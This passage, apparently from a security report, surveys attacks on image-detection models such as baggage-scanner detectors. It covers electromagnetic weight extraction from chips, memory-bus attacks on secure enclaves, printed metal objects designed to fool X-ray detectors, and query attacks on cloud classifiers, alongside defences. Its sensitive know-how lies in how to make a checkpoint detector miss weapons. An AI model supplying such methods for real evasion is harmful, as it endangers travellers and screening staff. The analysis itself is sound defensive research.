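where x_j is the next input and w_j the next weight. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous sum can guess the next weight, predict how the field should vary over many runs, and compare the prediction with the measurements. The best match among about 35,000 possible values gives the weight. Then the attacker moves on to the next one.

On the Jetson Nano, the team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier that they had filled with random weights for the test. The full network has millions of parameters, and an attacker cannot compute its gradient without the remaining layers. Once the measurements are ready, each weight takes about six minutes to extract. Extracting a million weights would take more than eleven years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines.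 Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for a full extraction but that a state or a well-funded company would have them.

The newer Orin Nano needed fewer measurements, but the team recovered only 316 parameters from it. After the first layer, its chip combines four weights in each step, so an attacker has to consider about four billion combinations instead of 256 values. The team suggests choosing inputs that cancel three of the four weights, but did not show that this works in deeper layers.

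Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the devices. A scanner manufacturer cannot follow this advice if the attacker owns the scanner. The team suggests electromagnetic shielding and shuffling the order of the multiplications, which would slow the model.

### Architecture without weights

Both of these methods assume that the attacker already knows the network's architecture, meaning the type, size and arrangement of its layers. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered only the architecture, from a model running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks on small devices. They measured the electromagnetic field around the chip while it ran the hidden model. Then, for each layer in turn, they ran thousands of possible layers on the same chip and looked for the one whose field matched most closely.

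Across 18 vision models, including object detectors, the researchers identified the layers' settings with an average accuracy of 99.91%. Most of the errors were tiny, such as finding 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. In a press release, NC State, the researchers' university, said that the technique had recreated a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy. This is misleading because the attack doesn't recover the model's weights, which the paper lists as a limitation. Without suitable weights, a network with the same architecture is no better at finding a knife than an untrained one.

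The architecture is still useful to an attacker. It would supply the information missing from an attack like BarraCUDA, though the two teams worked on different chips and neither produced a complete copy of a model. An attacker could also train a surrogate with the same architecture, which may make transfer attacks more effective. In many cases an attacker could probably guess the architecture anyway, because developers often start from published designs; SafetyCore's model, for example, resembled ResNet.

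| Attack | What it recovers | Access needed | Equipment | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan chain (Potluri and Aysu) | Weights and biases, in simulation | The chip's test mode, a map of its scan chain, and the architecture | A connection to the test port and software to solve the equations | Up to about 43,000 queries for the networks tested; no time given |
| BarraCUDA (Horvath and colleagues) | Weights and some biases from the first layers | An opened device without its heatsink, known inputs, an identical device to practise on, and the architecture | A small electromagnetic probe and a fast oscilloscope | Jetson Nano: 11 to 12 days of preparation, then 6 minutes per weight. Orin Nano: 2 days, then 5 minutes per weight |
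| TPUXtract (Kurian and colleagues) | Architecture only | An opened device on which the attacker can also run other models | A probe on a motorised table, an oscilloscope, and hardware to time the measurements | About 3 hours per layer |

The largest object detector in the TPUXtract tests has 242 layers, so extracting it at three hours per layer would take about a month. That would deter a casual thief, but someone who owned a scanner could leave the equipment running.

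### Attacks on secure enclaves

Since 2025, several teams have broken the enclaves in server processors with cheap equipment. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed one such attack, TEE.fail, in October 2025. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they built their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

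The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can record the encrypted forms of known values and recognise them when they appear again. The team used this to recover the key that Intel's enclaves rely on to sign attestations, from a machine that passed Intel's own checks as fully trusted and up to date. On AMD's latest server processors, they recovered signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. The attacker must also control the operating system, as the owner of a scanner probably would.

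A stolen attestation key could be enough to get a detector's weights if the manufacturer released the decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation. The attacker could forge an attestation and receive the decryption key on an unprotected computer. Chuang and colleagues similarly ran programs without any protection and still passed the attestation check in Nvidia's system for protecting AI workloads. They did not extract a vision model, but a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's weights from an enclave by observing encrypted data.

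*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that discards some of the data on its way to memory and does not depend on reading encrypted data. It uses an interposer built from $159 worth of parts. The processor reads the old contents as if they were new, because the encryption does not check that data is current. On Intel's processors, the team used this to make their own virtual machine pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs physical access once, for a few minutes, to install the interposer, and can do the rest through software.

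Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access to be outside their threat models. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot correct the encryption in current processors with an update. Nvidia also acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel and AMD repeated their position after DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

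AMD responded differently to Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. The attack needs no physical access and exploits flaws in how a machine sets up its memory when it starts. A dishonest cloud company can use it to read the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and that AMD issued firmware updates. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described another software attack, which extracts the secret that an older generation of AMD server processors uses to derive its attestation key.

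The manufacturers' position makes sense for a cloud company's data centre, where guards and locked rooms keep most people away from the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about physical attacks on enclaves. The position makes much less sense for a scanner that an attacker has bought, because the buyer has physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues report that, since their disclosure, some services have begun to check that an enclave is in a secure data centre before they trust it. A scanner manufacturer that applied this rule would have to refuse every enclave at a checkpoint and run the model in a data centre instead.

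De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a dishonest technician could install an interposer in a data centre, or that someone could tamper with the hardware during delivery. But these attackers need inside access, whereas the owner of a scanner can work undisturbed.

These results concern only server processors with particular kinds of memory encryption, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that people with ordinary laptops and phones need not worry about DDRop. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted this class of attack because their encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection when it raised the memory limit for an enclave from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A small detection model might fit within the older limit, but a manufacturer would need a processor with the older design.

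### What on-device inference offers in exchange

The main advantage of on-device inference is that people do not have to send their images to anyone. If SafetyCore ran on a server, Google would receive every picture it checked, including the intimate ones the service exists to find. Google could promise to delete them, but users would have to trust that promise, and an intruder on the server might copy the pictures before they were deleted.

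Running SafetyCore on the phone seems a good choice, even though its model can be extracted. The worst an attacker can do with the extracted model is show someone an explicit picture without a warning or get a harmless one blurred. Neither seems bad enough to justify collecting everyone's private pictures.

The privacy argument is weaker for a baggage scanner. Passengers have no choice about the scan, and the checkpoint's staff can see the image wherever the model runs. An image of a suitcase is also less sensitive than one of a body, and a missed weapon is much worse than a missed warning on a phone.

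On-device inference also protects images only from people who cannot get near the device. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack on Google's Edge TPU that recovers the model's input from the chip's electromagnetic field. The attack is little threat to a phone in its owner's pocket. A scanner in a public building is easier to reach, although an attacker would still have to attach a probe to it unnoticed.

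The other advantage is that the device needs no network, so it can answer without waiting for a server and keeps working when the connection fails. A checkpoint that used remote inference could keep a backup model inside the scanner, but whoever bought the scanner could then extract it. If the backup were a smaller version of the server's model, trained on the same scans, it would probably be an excellent surrogate for the server's model.

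## Printed metal objects that fooled X-ray detectors through a substitute model

Extracting weights from a chip can take months or years, and a scanner that uses a remote model has no weights to extract. An attacker can instead design the attack on a substitute model. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on X-ray scanners with X-Adv, a method for designing metal objects that make a detector misjudge the other contents of a bag. They printed the objects in iron, scanned them in bags with a commercial X-ray machine, and gave the scans to several detectors, including some whose weights they had not used to design the objects.

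### Simulating the scanner

Many physical attacks on camera systems rely on colour, but ink is too thin to matter in an X-ray image, where intensity follows the attenuation law I = I₀ · exp(−μx). An attacker has to work with material, thickness and shape instead. Software adds the colours on a screener's monitor, showing organic materials such as clothes and plastic in orange, metals in blue and mixtures in green.

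Objects in a bag often overlap. A beam that crosses one object and then another comes out with intensity

I = I₀ · exp(−μ₁x₁) · exp(−μ₂x₂),

so each object multiplies the intensity by its own factor. Liu and colleagues added simulated objects to existing scans in a similar way, by multiplying the two images pixel by pixel.

They also needed a formula that links an object's shape to the scanner's picture of it, because without one they could not compute a gradient. Manufacturers keep their image processing secret, and it varies between machines. Liu and colleagues therefore scanned 36 samples of iron, aluminium and plastic and fitted a curve for each material:

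g(d) = a · exp(−b · d) + q,

where d is the thickness of material that the beam crosses, g is a colour value of the pixel, and a, b and q are numbers chosen to match the measurements. The fitted curves explained more than 98% of the variation in colour saturation and brightness.

Because the curve is smooth, a program can calculate how a pixel would change if the object became slightly thicker at that point. The effect of a change in shape on the detector's loss is then a product of three factors:

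(change in loss per change in pixel) × (change in pixel per change in thickness) × (change in thickness per change in shape).

The attacker gets the first factor from the surrogate's weights, the second from the fitted curve, and the third from the object's geometry. The attacker can therefore use gradients to design a solid object, much as Goodfellow and colleagues used them to alter pixels.

Fitting the curves required a working scanner but not access to its detection model. Someone who bought a scanner that relied on a remote detection model could do the same, as long as the machine still displayed its images. They might not need the same model of scanner as the target, because Liu and colleagues fitted their curves on one model and tested the printed objects on another.

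### Searching for a shape and a position

The program starts each object as a sphere made of a mesh of connected points, then repeatedly moves the points in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss. A penalty discourages neighbouring points from moving in very different ways, because a badly distorted object might be impossible to print.

The choice of position has no gradient, so Liu and colleagues defined a grid of possible positions and trained a second network to choose among them by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward). The reward was higher when an object at the chosen position increased the surrogate's loss. They did not let the objects cover the prohibited item, since hiding something behind metal is ordinary concealment.

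The two searches together took about 68 seconds for a batch of ten scans on one consumer graphics card. Even with surrogate training included, this is far less work than reading weights from a chip.

### Attacks with and without the target's weights

Liu and colleagues began with digital tests on OPIXray, a public collection of scans that contain knives and other cutting tools. They attacked two general-purpose object detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and two detectors they describe as SSD models designed for X-ray images, DOAM and LIM.

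Attacks computed with DOAM's own weights lowered its mAP from 74.02 to 23.05. Plain spheres lowered it only to 67.79, so most of the damage came from the computed shapes and positions rather than the extra metal. The researchers then used each detector as a surrogate for the other three.

| Target | mAP without an attack | Attack designed with the target's weights | Attack designed on the best surrogate | Attack designed on the worst surrogate |
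|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23 | 19.20 | 26.90 (LIM) | 45.60 (Faster R-CNN) |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 23.33 | 28.37 (LIM) | 30.01 (SSD) |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 23.05 | 38.59 (LIM) | 55.12 (Faster R-CNN) |
| LIM | 73.07 | 22.46 | 39.31 (SSD) | 53.67 (Faster R-CNN) |

On average across the twelve pairs, an attack designed on a surrogate caused about two-thirds of the drop in mAP caused by an attack designed with the target's weights. The average was about the same on HiXray, the collection of airport scans. In the linear example, a surrogate would need the right sign for about 83% of the pixels to cause two-thirds of the drop.

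Faster R-CNN was the worst surrogate for attacking the other three detectors, which are all versions of SSD, but it was itself vulnerable to attacks designed on any of them. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that an unusual architecture will protect a hidden model.

The surrogates in these tests had big advantages, because all four detectors were built on the same image-processing network, VGG-16, and had learned from the same training scans. A real attacker would probably not have the manufacturer's scans. Liu and colleagues came closer to that situation in another experiment. They designed objects on a DOAM detector trained on HiXray, where the prohibited items include lighters, batteries and liquids, and used them against a DOAM detector trained on OPIXray's knives. The target's mAP fell to 29.40, compared with 23.05 when they used its own weights. The attack still worked with different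 training scans and prohibited items, although the surrogate and target shared an architecture.

### The physical test

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues used DOAM to design 16 objects, which they printed in iron. They packed the objects with belongings borrowed from staff and students and produced 80 scans. The target detectors had been trained on 4,537 scans that the team made with the same type of machine.

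| Detector | mAP without the objects | Best positions | After small shifts and rotations | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.35 | 33.16 | 50.97 | 76.17 |
| LIM | 96.20 | 29.46 | 51.38 | 77.26 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35 | 24.67 | 57.38 | 75.57 |

Faster R-CNN and LIM did even worse than DOAM when the objects were in the best positions. With only 80 scans, the differences between the detectors may be due to chance, but the test showed no sign that using a surrogate weakened the attack.

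Position made a much bigger difference. Small shifts and rotations removed almost half of the attack's effect on Faster R-CNN, and random placement removed almost three-quarters. Some of the remaining drop in mAP may not have come from the objects' shapes, since plain spheres also lowered mAP in the digital tests. A real bag's contents can move after packing, and the traveller does not control exactly how the bag passes through the machine.

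### From a lower mAP to a missed weapon

A drop in mAP does not necessarily mean that the detector missed more weapons. The main version of X-Adv is designed to make the detector give any wrong label. If the detector mistakes a folding knife for a utility knife, its mAP falls, but the scanner still raises an alarm. The attack also produced many high-confidence false detections, which could lead a checkpoint officer to open the bag.

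Liu and colleagues also tried a version that pushes the detector towards seeing only background. In the digital test on DOAM, it lowered mAP, the usual measure, less than the main version did, to 38.82. But it caused 1,632 misses in a test set of 1,776 scans, compared with 1,274 for the main version, which makes it more dangerous at a checkpoint. They counted a detection only if its confidence was at least 0.8, so a scanner with a lower alarm threshold would have caught some of the missed items.

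The physical test also left out two important parts of a real checkpoint, the scanner's own detection software and human inspectors. Liu and colleagues scanned scissors and three kinds of knives with a commercial scanner, but ran their own detectors on the images because the scanner's software is a trade secret. They say that inspectors would still make it hard to get a prohibited item through. An "image on alarm only" lane would lack this safeguard.

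X-Adv was designed for flat images taken from a fixed direction. A detector that combines a CT scanner's many views is probably harder to mislead, but the experiments did not test this.

Liu and colleagues reported their results and suggested defences to two companies that provide X-ray inspection services and to an airport user. They also released their code and dataset, which can help defenders train detectors but can also make the method easier to copy.

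### Public scans as material for surrogates

A substitute model needs training data, and there is plenty for ordinary X-ray scanners. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 earlier collections of security scans, 11 of them public, and adds a new one, STCray.

| Collection | Scans | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SIXray | 1,059,231, of which 8,929 show prohibited items | Bags from subway stations |
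| OPIXray | 8,885 | Five types of cutting tools |
| HiXray | 45,364 | Eight categories, from airport scanners |
| PIDray | 124,486, of which 47,677 show prohibited items | Deliberately hidden items |
| STCray | 46,642 | 21 categories, including explosives and 3D-printed guns |

Velayudhan and colleagues spent about 3,109 hours packing, scanning and labelling bags for STCray, and an attacker who downloads the collection benefits from that work. The images are flat, however, so they are less suitable for imitating a detector that works on CT scans. DHS's synthetic scans may be closer to such a detector's input, but there are only 250 of them.

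Scans from one manufacturer's machine can also train a detector for another's. *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues at Durham University, used scans of carry-on bags from a Smiths Detection machine and of metro passengers' bags from a Nuctech machine. The best detector scored 85 mAP at finding guns and knives in the Nuctech scans after training on the Smiths scans, and 91 when the two sets were swapped. The best scores for detectors trained and tested on scans from the same machine were similar, at 88 and 86, although the 88 also included gun parts.

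These results suggest that detectors learn features that do not depend on the scanner. Metal absorbs X-rays in much the same way in any machine, and a gun has roughly the same outline in most images. Detectors that rely on the same features may also make the same mistakes, and transfer attacks depend on these shared mistakes.

Gaus and colleagues found some evidence that different detectors share mistakes. They put L-shaped metal brackets in bags and scanned them with a third manufacturer's machine. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on the Smiths scans mistook harmless bags with brackets for threats 11.5% of the time, and one trained on the Nuctech scans did so 10% of the time. Both had false alarm rates below 0.5% on their usual scans. However, these false alarms would not help a smuggler, who needs the detector to miss a threat.

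Detectors do not always adapt this well to another machine. Velayudhan and colleagues cite research in which existing methods struggled with scans from several vendors because the hardware and image processing differed. Guns and knives may be an easy case, since their shapes are distinctive. A substitute model for an explosives detector might need scans much closer to the target's.

Outside security screening, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors have a generative model reconstruct an image, then measure how much the result differs from the original. With full access to a detector, the researchers reduced its accuracy to almost zero. When they built the attack on a surrogate model that used a different method and different training data, the target's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.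 Jiang and colleagues attribute this to all three detectors' reliance on reconstruction errors. X-ray detectors likewise all depend on how materials absorb the beam.

### An attacker who knows less

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, argue that most research on transfer attacks gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it has the target's training data and full list of categories, though not its weights. They varied how much training data and how many categories the surrogate and the target shared, using several collections of ordinary photographs and small images. Much like a smuggler at a checkpoint, the attacker could not query the target and had only one chance, because a failed attack would alert the defender.

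Success here means the drop in the target model's accuracy. On the Mini-ImageNet image collection, the attack lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points when the substitute and target models shared half of their categories and three-quarters of the training images for those categories. That was a larger drop than in any neighbouring setting, including some with more overlap. More shared training data went with more successful attacks on Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but with less successful ones on CIFAR-10.

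The results also varied more between runs when the models had few categories in common. This is a serious problem for an attacker who expects to be arrested if the attack fails, because it might work very well or hardly at all, and they would not know which until they tried it.

Richards and colleagues then reduced this uncertainty by modifying the attack to ignore a random selection of the surrogate's categories at each step, so that the result does not depend too heavily on any one of them. The modified attack's success varied much less with the number of shared categories. Attackers could use it to estimate a lower bound on their chance of success before an attempt, and defenders could use it to estimate the risk.

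The findings of Richards and colleagues differ from those of X-Adv but do not directly contradict them. Richards and colleagues changed pixels in photographs and counted wrong labels, whereas Liu and colleagues, in X-Adv, added objects to X-ray scans and measured mAP. In X-Adv's test with different training data and prohibited items, the attack lost only about an eighth of its effect. X-ray scans may resemble one another more than photographs do, which would make it easier to build a good surrogate. But Liu and colleagues tested only one architecture and one pair of collections, so an attacker could not count on doing as well against an unknown scanner.

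### Estimating the risk from transfer attacks

A manufacturer would like to know in advance how vulnerable its hidden model is. Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that testing every possible surrogate and attack is infeasible. They suggest testing with some surrogates that resemble the target and some that don't.

Cox and Bunzel measure the resemblance between two networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester feeds both networks the same images, records their internal activity, and works out which images produce similar activity in each network. CKA then compares the two patterns on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest treating two networks as similar if they score above about 0.55 and dissimilar if they score below about 0.35, because most image networks of the usual type score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other. Cox and Bunzel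 have not tested the proposal in new experiments, and the right thresholds for X-ray detectors may be different.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common practice of testing with a single surrogate can overestimate how well attacks transfer in general. A high success rate may only mean that the tester picked a surrogate that suits the target. This concern applies to Liu and colleagues' physical test, which used only DOAM as a surrogate. Their digital tests are more informative because they include all twelve pairs.

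Researchers disagree about whether robust models make better surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that they do, which would mean that publishing a robust model could help attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they resisted white-box attacks and used models from across the ranking as surrogates. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Robustness therefore did not reliably predict which surrogate would work best, though it might still matter for a particular attack.

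### Training detectors to resist the objects

Liu and colleagues tested three defences, all of which would work wherever the model runs. The simplest, adding plain blue and orange patches to some of the training scans, doesn't require the defender to know how to design adversarial objects. It raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23.05 to 46.69 in the digital test and from 33.16 to 51.16 in the physical test, with little effect on ordinary scans.

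Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise scans that contain adversarial objects. They trained it on objects designed by an older method and tested it on objects designed by X-Adv. On OPIXray its accuracy was only 62.66%, or 56.66% when the training objects came from a different surrogate model. They concluded that the classifier did not generalise. But its area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks adversarial scans above ordinary ones, was over 96 out of 100 in both cases. This means the classifier separated the two kinds of scans well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A defender could correct the threshold with a few examples of the new attack, if they had any.

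The strongest defence was adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained an SSD detector on scans with X-Adv objects and tested it on scans with different X-Adv objects. It scored 53.47 mAP under attack, compared with 19.20 for the ordinary SSD detector. The training did not reduce accuracy on scans without an attack, where the detector scored 73.49. Training on projected gradient descent, the attack that Guyomard and colleagues used on SafetyCore, gave little protection. That attack makes small changes across the whole image, which look nothing like an added piece of metal.

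In physical tests, the detector trained on X-Adv objects averaged 59.15 under attack, with scores ranging from 89.18 for scissors to 17.54 for one type of knife. A manufacturer that looked only at the average might miss a serious weakness.

Richards and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable when the attacker's surrogate has learned different categories from the target model. In tests with few shared categories, it lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with ordinary training. They suggest that a model can become too specialised in resisting attacks based on its own categories. A scanner manufacturer should therefore test a robust detector against surrogates trained on other datasets, as well as against the attacks used in its training.

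*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many companies can do without robust training because attacks are improbable in most business contexts. Security checkpoints are different because they exist to stop people who are trying to get past them, and a single miss could be disastrous. X-Adv's results also suggest that an X-ray detector can lose very little accuracy from robust training.

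### A defence that needs secret weights

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who has its weights. If the weights are secret, the defender can prepare for a weaker attacker. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can use only public models as surrogates and can't run a query attack. They say the assumption about queries suits security tasks in which a failed attempt gets the attacker caught.

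The defender can download the same public models as the attacker. In a preliminary experiment, Sitawarin and colleagues trained four defended models, each against attacks from a different public model. If the defender chose among the four at random, with the best possible odds, and the attacker also chose as well as possible, the defender would classify 73% of the adversarial images correctly. A single model trained against attacks from all four public models did better, classifying over 90% correctly against each.

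PubDef, the finished method, also trains a single model, using adversarial examples from three or four public models trained in different ways. These examples do not depend on the model being trained, so the defender can prepare them in advance. This takes less computation than ordinary adversarial training, which has to generate new examples as the model changes.

Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods and judged each target by the most successful of the resulting 264 attacks. Their tests included ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

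| Target | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Hiding the weights of the undefended model gave it no protection against the best of these attacks. A model trained with PubDef still classified most of the images correctly when its weights were hidden, but its accuracy fell to zero when Sitawarin and colleagues used those weights to attack it. PubDef works only while the weights stay secret, so it would be a poor choice for a model inside a scanner that someone can buy.

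Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined, well-funded attacker could probably train a private surrogate and might then get past PubDef. They also tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and an added metal object exceeds that limit. Both problems apply to scanners, because anyone can download X-ray scans to train a surrogate and a smuggler can put objects in a bag. A manufacturer could adapt the method by training its own surrogates on the public collections, designing objects against them with X-Adv, and adding the results to the hidden detector's training data. This seems promising but would need testing on real scanners.

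### What secrecy adds when the surrogate is good

In Liu and colleagues' digital tests on undefended X-ray detectors, hiding the weights would have prevented about a third of the drop in mAP on average, and as little as an eighth against the best surrogates. This protection is modest, but the surrogates were trained on the same data as the targets. Hiding the weights would probably help more if the manufacturer's training data were also private, though the experiment with two different collections suggests it might not help much more.

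Secrecy may do more to prevent the kind of rehearsal the Secure 1000 team relied on. An attacker with the real detector could check whether a packed bag still got through after its contents shifted. With only a surrogate, the attacker would not know the real detector's alarm threshold or whether its maker had trained it on similar objects. Richards and colleagues' results suggest that this uncertainty can be large, although a better method can reduce it.

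These benefits also depend on keeping closely related models secret. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, systems of the same robust family tend to be sensitive in the same parts of an image, so an attacker who breaks into one can learn the weaknesses of the others. If a manufacturer moved its newest detector to a server but left last year's version in older machines, an attacker could use the older version as a substitute, as they could a backup model inside the scanner.

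## Cloud image classifiers attacked through repeated queries

An attacker who designs an object on a surrogate model cannot be sure that the hidden model will miss it. If the attacker can send inputs to the hidden model, they can check, and use each answer to improve the next attempt. Researchers usually test these query attacks on image classifiers that they run themselves, but some have attacked commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision, which labels customers' pictures. Google keeps the model's weights on its servers and returns only the answers, so it is a form of remote inference that anyone can pay to query.

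In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues altered an image until it looked like a photograph of skiers but Google's service labelled it "dog". They had no access to the model's weights and used only the service's responses to their queries.

### Estimating a gradient from answers

An attacker without the weights can estimate a gradient by changing the image slightly and seeing how the score changes. Doing this one value at a time is slow, because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and testing each in both directions takes 536,406 queries for a single step of the attack.

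Ilyas and colleagues changed all the values at once. They added a faint pattern of random noise to the image and recorded the score for the label they wanted, then subtracted the same pattern and recorded the score again. If adding the pattern gives the higher score, the attacker should move the image towards the pattern, and otherwise away from it. Averaging over n patterns gives an estimate of the gradient,

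g = (1 / 2σn) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where x is the image, P is the score, uᵢ is the i-th noise pattern and σ is a small number that sets the strength of the noise. For a small σ, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the rate at which the score rises along uᵢ. The noise at one pixel is unrelated to the noise at any other, so over many patterns the effects of the other pixels cancel, and each pixel is left with its own value in the gradient.

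The estimate is rough when the attacker uses few patterns. Against the linear detector with 10,000 pixels, an attacker who uses 25 patterns (50 queries) gets the right sign for only about 52% of the pixels. Changing each pixel by the permitted 0.02 then lowers the score by about 0.08. Guessing the signs typically moves the score by 0.02, and using the signs of the real weights would lower it by 2.0. To match the surrogate that had 60% of the signs right, the attacker would need about 640 patterns, or 1,280 queries.

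Rough estimates are good enough because the attacker takes many steps and the errors in one step are unrelated to those in the next. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate.

### All scores, one score or only a label

The team attacked an ImageNet classifier under three sets of rules to measure how much the classifier's answers matter. For each image, they chose a wrong label at random and counted the attack as a success only if the classifier gave that label. The attack could change each pixel by at most 5% of its full range.

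| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,650 |
| The top label and its score | 93.7% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.8 million |

If the classifier returns only the top label and its score, an attacker who starts from the photo of skiers gets no score for "dog" and can't tell which changes would raise it. Ilyas and colleagues instead started from an image that already had the label they wanted and changed it in small steps towards the original image, keeping that label ranked first.

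When they had no scores, Ilyas and colleagues estimated one by adding faint random noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the classifier still ranked the wanted label first. The more firmly the classifier labels an image "dog", the more often that label survives the noise. Each estimate takes 50 queries instead of one, which explains most of the rise from about 50,000 queries to 2.8 million. At the price they quote for another commercial service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the 2.8 million queries would have cost about $6,700.

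Google's service fell between these cases. It returned a list of labels that varied in length, with confidence scores that were not probabilities, and the team did not know all the labels it could give. They doubled the allowed change per pixel and started from a photograph of a dog. The finished image looked like the skiers, but the service gave "dog" a score of 91%. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the attack would have worked on Google's service.

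### Fewer queries since 2018

*The Cost of Learning from the Best*, presented by Wei, Zhang and colleagues at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2019, showed that hosting a model in the cloud may not keep it secret. Developers often build a detector on top of a published network that already extracts useful image features. The team prepared images that disrupted each of the popular published networks and sent them to a cloud object-detection service. The image that lowered the service's score most revealed which network it was built on. The team then used that network's public weights to compute attacks, which evaded the service 33% of the time with two queries and 86% of the time with up to 100. A security scanner built on a published network would have the same weakness, even if its manufacturer never released the scanner's own weights.

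Attackers can reduce the number of queries further by also using surrogate models. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack that used 20 surrogate models changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries each.

By 2026, attackers could fool cloud image classifiers with about 20 queries, without a surrogate model or confidence scores. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the DPAttack method on four commercial services. With the same 5% limit on each pixel, one version changed the top label for 100% of the images on Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% on Baidu's service and 75% on Tencent's, using an average of 19 or 20 queries on each service.

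DPAttack works with a pattern that brightens some pixels and darkens the rest. The attacker finds how strong the pattern must be to change the label, then reverses it in one group of pixels and keeps the reversal if a weaker pattern is now enough. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that attacks of this type gradually approach the signs of the gradient, which the fast gradient sign method computes directly from the model's weights. The attacker does not need every sign. In earlier experiments the team cites, getting the signs of the largest 20% to 30% of gradient components right was enough for a success rate above 70%. DPAttack also starts from a better pattern than its predecessors because it uses statistics of the image itself, which the attacker can compute without queries.

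The fall from 2.8 million queries to 20 exaggerates the progress, because the two attacks had different goals. Ilyas and colleagues had to produce one particular wrong label, while DPAttack succeeded if the top label changed at all. A service with thousands of labels may have several that fit a picture almost equally well, so a small change to the picture can alter which one ranks first. A smuggler needs the detector to miss a weapon, which is probably harder than making a classifier confuse two breeds of dog.

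DPAttack's results on other models are weaker. Against the object detector Faster R-CNN, its best version succeeded on 43.5% of images within 50 queries. Within 1,000 queries, it succeeded on about half the images against a robust ImageNet classifier and more than 95% against an ordinary classifier of a different design. Robust training therefore also helps against query attacks, whether the model runs locally or remotely.

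### Repeating the attack at a checkpoint

Suppose a checkpoint lane could scan 1,800 bags an hour, or one every two seconds. An attack with 10,000 queries would occupy it for about 5.6 hours, and one with 2.8 million would take about two months without a break. To keep up that rate, the attacker would have to change the bag's contents in two seconds. An attack with 20 queries would take 40 seconds at the same rate, so scanning time alone no longer gives much protection.

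But these attacks all edit image files, where the attacker can set every pixel exactly. To attack a scanner, they would have to reshape or move an object in a bag between scans, and even an unchanged bag gives a slightly different image each time. Small errors matter, since slight shifts and rotations removed much of the effect of X-Adv's printed objects. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) cites research reporting that query attacks can work on physical objects, but attacking a bag would probably take more queries than attacking an image file.

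The passenger also gets poor answers, since an officer may stop a bag for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Why total query counts mislead

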